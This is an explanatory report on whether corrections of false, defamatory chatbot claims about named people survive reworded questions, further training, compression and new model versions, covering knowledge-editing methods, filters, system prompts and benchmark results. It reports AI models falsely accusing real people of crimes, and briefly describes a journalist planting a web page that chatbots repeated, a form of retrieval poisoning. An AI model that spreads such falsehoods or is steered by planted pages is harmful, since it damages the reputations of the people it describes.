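# Whether corrections of false claims about people survive retraining and new AI model versions

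## What it means to correct a model about a person

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word is and picking one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up other people. Some of the answers contain false and damaging claims about real, named individuals. When one of those individuals complains, the developer can try to stop the model from making that specific claim while leaving the rest of its output unchanged. This report calls this a point correction. A point correction that works at first can fail later because developers change their products all the time, and it can fail for some users because they rarely phrase a question the way the complainant did.

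Suppose a town councillor named Maria Holt found false invoices in her council's accounts and reported them, and the official who wrote them went to prison. A resident types the prompt "Who is Maria Holt?" into a chatbot, which answers that she is a councillor with a conviction for fraud. Something similar happened to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) recounts that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower.

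### How the false claim arises

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces, until it predicts the text in an enormous collection of documents well. In post-training, they adjust the same numbers further so that the model answers questions usefully. The finished model has no separate record about Maria Holt that someone could open and correct. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database in response to a question and adds the pages it finds to the prompt.

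The training documents or the retrieved pages may be wrong. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that never took place. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim within about a day, according to Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). That speed suggests that the systems retrieved the article rather than learned it in training, since developers don't retrain large models overnight.

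A subtler error occurs when a model merges people who share a name, because every source can be correct. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, took 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, retrieved five passages for each name and had language models write a biography from them. Llama-13b-chat, an open model, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that combined a swimmer's 1936 birth date with the 1970 death of a man in American football. A standard scoring method, which checks each statement separately, gave the paragraph 100%. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, found similar merging when they gave models documents about different people with the same name. Newer systems still make this error. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had a concert cancelled after Google's AI summary wrongly attributed convictions for sexual offences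 to him. He told reporters that the material came from articles about another man with the same last name, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025).

Such errors can occur without a shared name. Microsoft's Copilot accused the German court reporter Martin Bernklau of crimes whose trials he had covered. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) infers, plausibly but without proof, that this happened because his name appeared too often beside the crimes in the training text. Holt faces the same risk because nearly every article about her contains the word "fraud".

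Most people have a different problem because the training data contains hardly anything about them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. The paper's explanation is that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model whose training data lacked a person's birthday has no basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and a single mention helps little. The paper concludes that, for a model fresh from pretraining, the share of wrong answers should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should give wrong dates for at least 20% of all the birthdays.

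Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate information about subjects that are rarer in their training data. The fabrications can be much more serious than a wrong date. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement from a European privacy group, describes how ChatGPT told the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children, in a story that correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

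The remedy depends on how the false claim arose. A false page can be taken down, but there is no such page to remove when a model has blended accurate articles, and a guess may have no source. Deleting the few documents that mention Maria Holt might even make a false guess about her more likely, because she would appear even less often in the training data. She usually cannot tell how the answer she sees was produced. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, warns that people may blame a model for something that a web search or an attached database supplied.

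### Five places for a fix

The developer can correct or remove the misleading documents in the training data and then retrain the model, which means training it again from the start so that no earlier weights carry over. Changing the documents without retraining does not affect a model already in use. CNIL ranks retraining as the most effective remedy because it corrects data inside the model itself, but accepts that the cost can be out of proportion to one person's request. It suggests that developers collect requests, handle them together at the next periodic retraining, and use filters until then.

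A cheaper option is to change the weights of the existing model. Fine-tuning does this through further training on a smaller set of data, such as a few hundred questions and answers saying that Maria Holt reported the fraud. In a knowledge edit, an algorithm calculates a small change to the weights that replaces one stored fact with another. Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. It tends to damage the model's other abilities. Binns and Edwards expect it to work best for people with enough written about them to appear in a model's answers but not so much that removing it all is unworkable, which might be true of a town councillor.

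A third place to make a correction is in the instructions given to the model. A conversation with a commercial chatbot typically begins with a system prompt, which is text from the developer that comes before anything the user types. The developer could add a line there stating that Councillor Holt reported the fraud and has no conviction. Similarly, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model would otherwise have denied it. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which had more recent training data. A correction made this way also may not reach every user. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in its own apps do not apply to its API, through which other companies' software uses the same models.

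When a chatbot retrieves web pages, a false claim can be corrected through its sources. The developer can exclude a bad page from the search, or the council can publish an accurate one. noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for people, but adds that the false data may still be in the model. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google later answered the hot-dog question by saying that no prominent technology journalist was known for competitive hot dog eating. Neither account establishes exactly what the company changed. Binns and Edwards point out that a model using retrieval may still summarise a good page badly or mix in material from its training.

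An output filter is software outside the model that blocks or rewrites an answer. It might look for the exact string "Maria Holt" or try to catch other ways of referring to her. Binns and Edwards expect both kinds of filter to miss some answers they should block and to block some they shouldn't. CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained, and warns that a blacklist can help outsiders work out who is on it.

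Instructions, retrieved pages and filters don't change the model's weights, so the model can still produce the false claim internally. Keeping a claim out of the output in this way is suppression. Binns and Edwards call such measures brittle, which seems right when a questioner is inventive. But suppression may well last longer than an edit to the weights when the developer replaces the model, because a filter can stay in place, while the edit is lost if the new model is trained from scratch.

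### What a fix may meet

The most common challenge to a correction is a differently worded question, which requires no change to the product. A resident may ask "Has anyone on the council been in trouble over invoices?", which never mentions Holt by name. With an ordinary database, one could run every possible query and inspect the results. Binns and Edwards explain that this would not work for a language model, because a prompt can be any text and small changes in it can produce quite different answers. In 2024 they were nonetheless optimistic that knowledge edits hold up across phrasings, though they described research on editing as still in its infancy.

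Developers also keep training a model after correcting it. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose, such as better computer code, can change the same weights that hold a correction. This is a concern because *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training on new individuals rapidly corrupts the associations a model has already stored. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run could also degrade a small edit. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, while pruning removes weights that contribute little. Both methods alter the trained weights in place, as *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) notes.

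A new version is a model that the developer releases in place of the old one. If the developer fine-tuned it from the old model, it keeps what the old weights held, except what the additional training erased. If the developer trained it from scratch, a correction can carry over only through the training data, and a new copy of the web may reintroduce the article that caused the error. Retraining can also fix the error by accident if newer documents contain enough information about Holt, much as newer data removed the need for Anthropic's line about the president.

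Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that nobody can recall such a model after its release. CNIL suggests requiring users by contract to use an updated version and encouraging them to delete or replace old ones. Neither measure will do much if someone with an old copy doesn't comply.

Maria Holt's case has thirty combinations of fix and change. The entries below are the expected results, based only on how the fixes and changes work, before considering any evidence. "If carried over" means the fix lasts only if the developer applies it again, and "absent" means the copy never had the fix.

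| Fix for Maria Holt | Reworded question | Fine-tuning | Compression | New version fine-tuned from the old | New version retrained from the start | Open copies downloaded before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: correct the documents about her, then retrain | Likely holds | Likely holds | Likely holds | Likely holds | If carried over | Absent |
| Weights: edit or fine-tune the existing model | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Lost | Absent |
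| Instructions: state that she reported the fraud | Likely holds | Likely holds | Likely holds | If carried over | If carried over | Absent |
| Web sources: publish an accurate page | At risk | Likely holds | Likely holds | Likely holds | Likely holds | Only if the copy searches the web |
| Output filter: block answers that call her a fraudster | At risk | Likely holds | Likely holds | If carried over | If carried over | Absent |

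The top row is optimistic because it assumes that bad documents caused the false claim. If the model produced the claim without a source, retraining on cleaner documents may just lead to a different unsupported claim. The accurate web page helps only when a question triggers a search and the search finds that page, so the correction may fail when a question leaves out Holt's name.

### When a correction has survived

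Holt's correction has survived one of these changes if it meets three conditions, each with its own test. The chatbot must never call her a fraudster, it must correctly say that she reported the fraud, and the correction must not affect its answers about other people, including anyone else called Maria Holt.

One answer without the false claim is weak evidence that the claim is gone, because models generate text partly at random. If the claim still appears in one answer out of a hundred, a tester who collects twenty answers has about an 82% chance of missing it, and would need roughly 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

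If the chatbot replies that it cannot discuss Maria Holt, the false claim is gone, but the chatbot still doesn't give the true answer, so the correction passes the first test and fails the second. A resident who wants to know what the councillor did about the invoices learns nothing and may suspect the worst. How much this matters depends on what Holt asked for. European data protection law has separate rights to erasure and to rectification. A refusal might satisfy someone who wants to disappear from the chatbot's answers, but Holt holds elected office and wants the record corrected.

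A crude fix can harm other people. A filter on Maria Holt's name also blocks answers about a second Maria Holt, a swimming coach in another county. A filter that blocks only answers containing both the name and the word "fraud" may spare the coach, but it also blocks the true statement that Maria Holt, the councillor, reported a fraud. A change to the model's weights can cause errors that are harder to detect. If it weakens the link between the fraud and everyone at the council, the chatbot may begin to describe the official who went to prison as innocent, and a tester who asks only about Holt will miss the error.

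## How an edit changes a model, and what that predicts

A model answers questions about Maria Holt with the same weights it uses for her council, for the other Maria Holt and for everyone else. Whether an edit reaches a reworded question, spreads to another person or lasts through further training therefore depends on how closely the model's internal representations of the question, the person or the new training text resemble that of the edited claim. The best-known editing methods are simple enough that we can work out these effects on paper.

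### The middle layers as a memory

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that many editing experiments use, has 28 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so in "Maria Holt" the vector at "Holt" can reflect "Maria". The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, suppresses most of the negative results, multiplies what remains by a second weight matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

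In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that this arrangement works like a memory. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Human experts found a recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers it was often a shared last word, and in the upper layers more often a topic, such as television shows. The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a model stores its information about Maria Holt in a single key and value. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word differed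 from that of every individual value.

Editing methods mostly use a coarser version of the same idea. They treat the whole pattern of activations between the two matrices as one key, k, and the output of the second matrix as one value, v. The layer looks up a value by computing Wk = v, where W is the second matrix. From here on, "key" and "value" have this meaning. A key is 16,384 numbers long in GPT-J and 6,400 in the older GPT-2 XL (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*).

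### Deriving the ROME update

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by editing W in one middle layer. ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For Holt, the prompt might be "In the invoice affair, Maria Holt was the", with "fraudster" as the old object and "whistleblower" as the new one.

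ROME computes a key for the subject, k∗, by running about 50 short texts through the model and averaging the keys at the last token of "Maria Holt". Each text has a few random words before her name, to make the key less dependent on context.

It also needs a value, v∗, that represents the new fact. Before any weights change, an optimisation searches for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "whistleblower" when it replaces the layer's normal output at Holt's name. The search penalises changes to how the model continues "Maria Holt is a", which is meant to preserve the rest of what the model has learned about her. In a defamation case this penalty could work against the correction, because if the unedited model continues with "convicted fraudster", the penalty favours keeping those words.

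What remains is to find new weights W′ that turn k∗ into v∗ and disturb everything else as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the model's existing knowledge, and V a matrix whose columns are the corresponding values. ROME assumes that training has already made W the best possible fit between them, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. A standard result for such fits gives

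WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Nobody can list all the keys in K, but the method only needs the product C = KKᵀ, which records how heavily existing keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The new weights should minimise ½‖W′K − V‖², half the total squared error on the old knowledge, under the condition that W′k∗ = v∗. The usual way to handle such a condition is to add it to the quantity being minimised with a vector of unknown multipliers, Λ:

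½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k∗ − v∗)

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

The old weights satisfy WC = VKᵀ, and subtracting this leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Multiplying both sides on the right by C⁻¹, the inverse of C, gives the update. Because C is symmetric, k∗ᵀC⁻¹ is the same as (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, so

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

To find Λ, multiply this by k∗ and require the result to equal v∗. The product (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗ is a single number, so one can divide by it:

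Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The numerator is the difference between the value the model should produce at Holt's name and the value it produces now. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the factor C⁻¹ steers the change towards directions that few existing keys use and away from crowded ones, where it would disturb more.

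### How much of the correction another question receives

The same formula gives the edit's effect on any other key k, such as the key that arises when someone asks about Holt in different words. Substituting Λ into the update gives

W′k = Wk + s(v∗ − Wk∗), with s = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

So the edit adds s(v∗ − Wk∗) to the layer's output for every input, where s measures how much the input's key overlaps with the edited key. For the edited key, s is 1.

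As a simplified example, let C be the identity matrix, which means that existing knowledge uses all directions equally, and let every key have length one. Then s is k∗ᵀk, the cosine of the angle between the two keys. A paraphrase such as "What part did Maria Holt play in the invoice affair?" might have a key that overlaps 0.8 with the edited one, so it would receive 80% of the correction. A question that describes the matter without naming her, such as "Has anyone on the council been in trouble over invoices?", might overlap only 0.1 and receive 10%.

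Whether 80% is enough depends on how strongly the model favoured the false answer before the edit. Suppose we measure its preference between "fraudster" and "whistleblower" in points, each of which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose also that the unedited model favours "fraudster" by 6 points however the question is worded, and that the full correction shifts the score 10 points towards "whistleblower".

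| Question | Overlap | Correction received | Balance after the edit | Chance of "fraudster" rather than "whistleblower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt used for the edit | 1.0 | 10 points | 4 points for "whistleblower" | about 2% |
| A paraphrase that names Holt | 0.8 | 8 points | 2 points for "whistleblower" | about 12% |
| A question that doesn't name her | 0.1 | 1 point | 5 points for "fraudster" | about 99% |

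The paraphrase would pass a test that checks only the most likely answer, but roughly one in eight residents would still read that Holt is a fraudster. If the model had favoured the false claim by 9 points, the paraphrase would have failed that test too.

An overlap of 0.8 may be too high. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) measured the similarity of real keys after taking C into account, and found that rephrasing or shuffling the words generally cut it from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. With a long context around the subject, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that a subject's keys in original and rephrased prompts diverge in higher layers, where edits also carry over less well to rephrasings.

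In one respect, the toy case understates the edit's effect on a question that doesn't name the person. A chatbot chooses each word based partly on what it has already written. If its answer begins "Yes, Councillor Maria Holt", her name sharply increases the overlap, and the edit can influence the words that follow, but it is too late to change the "Yes".

The swimming coach who shares Holt's name is a harder problem. These models process text from left to right, so in a text that opens "Maria Holt, who coaches swimming", the key at "Holt" forms before the model has processed anything about swimming. The key is identical to the one in a text about the councillor that opens with the same two words, so the edit applies the whole correction to the coach. Later words may counteract it, but the edited layer cannot separate the two women at "Holt". A prompt that starts with "The swimming coach Maria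 Holt" is more likely to avoid the error, because attention can carry "swimming coach" forward into the key.

### Other ways to make an edit

ROME edits one fact at a time, but a large developer might have thousands of complaints. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds on ROME with MEMIT, which writes a batch of facts at once and divides the change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, MEMIT calculates what the vector at the subject's name should be by the end of layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, MEMIT measures the keys again after each step.

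Within each layer, MEMIT drops ROME's strict condition that the new key must produce exactly the new value. It minimises the errors on old and new facts together:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W, K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R holds the differences between their target and current values, and C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old facts count. After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, 96.7% worked on the exact prompt, compared with 21.0% after 10,000 successive ROME edits. Researchers still regularly use MEMIT as a reference point. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) treats it as the representative method of its family.

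*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is stricter about protecting existing knowledge. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and finds the directions that those keys hardly use, which are those where K₀K₀ᵀ has an eigenvalue below 0.01. (The eigenvalue measures how heavily the keys use a direction.) A projection matrix P then removes every part of the edit Δ that lies outside these directions. The projected change satisfies ΔPK₀ = 0, up to the cut-off, so the layer's output for those facts stays the same.

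AlphaEdit's projection changes the overlap calculation. For a single correction, a paraphrase receives k∗ᵀPk / k∗ᵀPk∗ as much of the change as the edited prompt, so only the rarely used parts of the two keys count. Two questions about Holt could have similar keys overall but differ in those parts. AlphaEdit also computes its projection once, at the start, and relies on a separate penalty to protect earlier edits. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty grows as edits accumulate and increasingly restricts new ones. EvoEdit instead updates the projection after every edit, which would matter to a developer who receives complaints one by one.

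MEND learns how to edit instead of using a formula. Fine-tuning a model on a single example involves computing a gradient, which specifies how each weight should change. For one token and one weight matrix, the gradient has the form δuᵀ, where u is the input to the matrix and δ describes how its output should change. An ordinary fine-tuning step therefore affects another input u′ in proportion to uᵀu′, so overlap matters there too. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), Mitchell, Lin and colleagues train small networks that take u and δ and return adjusted versions of both. During training, each practice edit comes with a reworded question, whose answer should change, and an unrelated question, whose answer shouldn't. The networks can thus learn which differences in wording to ignore, at least for wordings like those in the practice set. They are specific to the model they were trained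 to edit. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that MEND gets worse as that model's weights move away from their starting values and eventually stops working.

Memory-based editors don't change the model's weights. SERAC, described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), stores each correction as text in a separate memory. When a question arrives, a small model called a scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored correction is relevant. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, another small model writes the answer from the question and that correction. Otherwise the original model answers without a correction. A question about Holt therefore gets the whole correction or none of it, depending on whether the classifier connects "trouble over invoices" with her. SERAC's training included some difficult connections.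 For example, the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" should also apply to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" This is a form of suppression, so the false claim can still appear whenever the classifier misses a question. However, a developer can attach the same memory and classifier to a different model without retraining them.

### Carrying the edit to a new version

A new version trained from scratch lacks the old edit, but someone who had saved the change to W could try adding it to the new model's weights. In the toy case, suppose the new model's keys are random directions in 16,384 dimensions, unrelated to the old ones. The overlap between two random directions averages zero, and its typical size is about one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, here 1/128. A correction worth 10 points would shrink to an effect of about 0.08 points in either direction, which is too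 small to matter in practice.

Real keys are not random. When Gupta and colleagues used small samples of keys from Llama 2, another open model, some samples didn't cover all the directions the method needs, which suggests that the keys were highly correlated. Two models that learned from similar text may also group people and topics in similar ways. But nothing makes training from a new random start put a given feature in the same position in the list, so these similarities wouldn't line up with the saved edit. Even a matching key wouldn't be enough for the edit to work, because only the old model's later layers learned to interpret v∗.

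A new version fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of the weights, instead starts with exactly the old keys, which then change gradually. If Holt's new key has an overlap of 0.9 with the old one, the edit still provides 9 of its 10 points. The additional training may also change W or how later layers use its output, and either could weaken the edit more than the change in the key does. *Moir* (2026) traced factual recall in several models before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. The overall pattern across layers stayed similar, though in the open model Qwen3 the most important layer moved from 8 to 14.

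The practical way to keep a correction in a new model version is to make the edit again. The developer has to keep the correction as words ("Maria Holt reported the fraud") and calculate a new k∗, v∗ and C for the new model. Estimating C used to take about 36 hours on one graphics processor for GPT-J. Gupta and colleagues got nearly the same editing performance with less than 0.3% of the text, which cuts the time to minutes. Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop a company that keeps good records from repeating a weight edit.

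### Training on documents instead of editing a line

A developer can also teach the model the correct fact through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes many invented documents that all state or assume the fact, and the developer fine-tunes the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), which compares this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting, the procedure starts with a description of a world in which the fact holds. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for individual documents of each type. It writes these documents in full, then criticises and revises them. For Holt, they might include council minutes, a newspaper report of the trial, a profile of her and an audit that credits her with finding the invoices.

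Training on varied documents might correct answers to more questions than a one-line edit does, because it makes the correction at many keys. In the toy case, the question about "trouble over invoices" overlapped only 0.1 with Holt's name, so it received only 1 point from the edit. Suppose one of the documents contains a sentence about "the councillor who noticed the false invoices", whose key overlaps 0.7 with the question. If training writes a 10-point correction there, the question receives 7 points from that sentence alone, which outweighs the 6 points in favour of "fraudster". Real training is more complicated than adding up points, since it also changes the keys, but variety should help for the same reason.

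Documents can also state a fact in both directions, while a ROME edit works in only one. For example, Meng and colleagues say that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An edit that makes the model continue "Maria Holt was the" with "whistleblower" may not change how it completes "The person who reported the council fraud was". A set of documents would naturally contain both kinds of sentence, along with consequences that a one-line edit leaves out, such as Holt staying in office while the official went to prison.

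A model trained on the documents may bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. *Believe It or Not* needed extra precautions to prevent this, including a marker at the start of every document. For Holt, a chatbot that mentions council fraud whenever someone asks about local government would be a poor result, even if it always gets her role right. Documents are easier to reuse than a change to the weights, though, because a developer can add them to the training data of any later model, including one trained from scratch.

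### Does it matter where the fact is?

ROME and MEMIT are based on a claim about where models store facts. To choose which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal vector. They then added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and restored the original vectors one at a time to see which raised it again. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, and feed-forward layers contributed much more at that position than attention did. ROME edits also worked best on rephrased prompts when made at around layer 18, close to the region tracing had identified.

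*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit where tracing locates a fact is weak evidence that the fact is stored there, because edits elsewhere might work just as well or better. In its tests, the layer where tracing located a fact predicted almost nothing about where an edit to that fact would succeed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) concludes that this makes the resource-intensive tracing step hard to justify. The traced location also depends on how the fact is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used three different sentences to trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and got layers 16, 12 and 20, although results tended to fall in a similar region of the model.

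The evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the more a layer mattered for recall, the better edits to it worked, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The paper still treats tracing as insufficient for choosing which layers to edit, and chose them by testing instead.

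The disagreement likely arises because finding a fact and overriding it are different tasks. A strong enough intervention anywhere between Holt's name and the answer can change "fraudster" to "whistleblower", wherever the model originally got "fraudster" from. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) examines what changes inside GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 after a successful edit. Attention in the middle and later layers was mainly responsible for promoting the new answer, even when the edit was to a feed-forward layer, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppressed the old one. This looks more like competition between two answers than the replacement of one record by another.

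### Predictions

The overlap formula predicts that an edit will work less often the more a question's wording differs from the prompt used to make the edit. The edit should work more often on questions that name Holt than on questions that only describe her, and documents should narrow that gap. If edits worked equally well at every level of overlap, the key-value picture would be wrong, or at least useless for this purpose.

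Side effects should be worst for people whose keys resemble Holt's, such as her namesake. Questions about randomly chosen facts could therefore make an edit look safer than it is. Meng and colleagues make the same criticism of a common test set, because its unrelated questions rarely concern subjects close to the edited one.

When an edit fails, the model should tend to repeat the original false claim rather than make a new error. ROME's W′ is the old matrix W plus a correction, so whatever produced "fraudster" is still there, offset by the correction. Anything that weakens the correction's effect, whether a distant paraphrase, less precise weights or further training, should make the old answer more likely.

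For fine-tuning, the calculation predicts a gradual and uneven loss, with each edit's survival depending on how far its key and the surrounding weights move. AlphaEdit is a useful test because there are theoretical reasons to expect its edits to be fragile and others to expect them to last. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's. They suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. But in plain gradient descent, training examples don't change the weights in directions their keys don't use. If AlphaEdit's corrections are fragile, the cause may instead be that fine-tuning shifts Holt's key, whose component in those directions could be small and easily disturbed. Measuring her key before and after the training would help distinguish the two explanations.

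To test the objection about location, an experimenter could edit the same fact in two copies of a model, one at the layer that tracing identifies and the other at a layer where the edit initially works equally well, and then fine-tune both. If the model keeps the fact at the traced location, the edit there might last longer. If the two edits fade at the same rate, developers can skip the tracing and choose the layer by trial and error.

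## Experiments on reworded questions

The overlap calculation predicts that an edit weakens as a question becomes less similar to the prompt used to make the edit. Researchers have checked this on many thousands of edits. By the usual scores, an edit to the weights mostly carries over to a close paraphrase. It works much less well when the model writes a full answer, when the question leaves out the person's name or when the user argues with the model.

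### CounterFact and zsRE

Most papers on knowledge editing report results on the same two test sets. Meng and colleagues built one of them, CounterFact, to test ROME. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true fact with a false one, so a model that gives the false answer afterwards almost certainly got it from the edit. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reproduces a record about the composer Leonardo Balada. The edit should change the completion of "Leonardo Balada found employment in" from Pittsburgh to Paris. It should also change the completion of a paraphrase, which puts an irrelevant sentence about an army camp before "Leonardo Balada worked in". The prompt "Carlo Rovelli was employed in" should still produce Pittsburgh, because Rovelli is a neighbour, meaning another subject for whom the old answer is true.

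zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, uses questions. One item is "What company built USS Leedstown (APA-56)?", with Bethlehem Steel as the new answer. The paraphrase replaces "built" with "manufactures", and an unrelated question asks the age of a soap opera actress.

Both sets give scores for efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity. Let P′(x | q) be the probability that the edited model answers prompt q with x. On CounterFact the scores are:

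- efficacy: the share of edits for which P′(new | edit prompt) > P′(old | edit prompt)
- paraphrase success: the share of paraphrases for which P′(new | paraphrase) > P′(old | paraphrase)
- specificity: the share of neighbour prompts for which P′(old | neighbour prompt) > P′(new | neighbour prompt)

On GPT-J, ROME reached 99.9% efficacy, 99.1% paraphrase success and 78.9% specificity, compared with 83.0% specificity for the unedited model.

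For efficacy and paraphrase success, zsRE requires the new answer to be the most probable of all:

new = argmaxₓ P′(x | q)

Specificity on zsRE is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly. GPT-2 XL got only 24.2% of them right both before and after ROME edits, so the test detected no damage.

zsRE's rule is stricter than CounterFact's because it requires the new answer to be more likely than every other answer, not just the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to replace "fraudster" with "whistleblower", and the edited model completes "In the invoice affair, Maria Holt was the" with "defendant" 30% of the time, "whistleblower" 5% and "fraudster" 4%. The edit passes CounterFact's rule because "whistleblower" is more likely than "fraudster", although residents will more often read that Holt was a defendant. Even zsRE's rule is lenient for a case like hers, since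 an edit could pass it with "whistleblower" at 40% and "fraudster" at 35%.

Pohl and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J on 2,048 CounterFact records, 16 at a time, and scored the same edits by different rules. Across all the test prompts, including those about neighbours, MEMIT scored 86.6% by CounterFact's rule and 31.2% by zsRE's. When they let the model write 20 tokens and searched the text for the expected answer, the score was 46.2%. Among four methods, MEMIT ranked first by CounterFact's rule but last by zsRE's, where putting the new facts in the prompt did best.

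Searching an answer for the expected word can also give misleading results. The expected completion of "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" was Rome. The search counted an answer about his career in the Italian parliament as correct because the answer later gave Rome as his birthplace. A search for "whistleblower" would similarly accept "Holt was convicted after a whistleblower came forward".

### Letting the model finish its answer

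Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer before checking each next word, instead of letting the model write its own answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have begun with "Carlos", the test still supplies "Horacio" and gives the model credit if it then predicts "Coppola". The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't show what the model would have written next.

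Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They assembled 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering sets and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. This test is closer to a real correction than CounterFact is. Some of the errors were about people, and one edit taught the model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded on an average of 38.5% of 12,715 questions, compared with about 96% under the usual procedure. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

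For ROME, most of the loss came from what the model wrote after the correct answer. In a test on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b, ROME scored 95.4% when the testers cut each answer to the length of the correct one, and 47.8% on full answers. Some models repeated themselves, and others contradicted the edit or added new errors. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". For Holt, "the whistleblower, who was later convicted of fraud" would pass if it were cut after "whistleblower". Putting a task instruction before the question, as commercial products do, helped the model to stop but weakened the edit. ROME then scored 78.3% on shortened answers and 55.6% on full ones.

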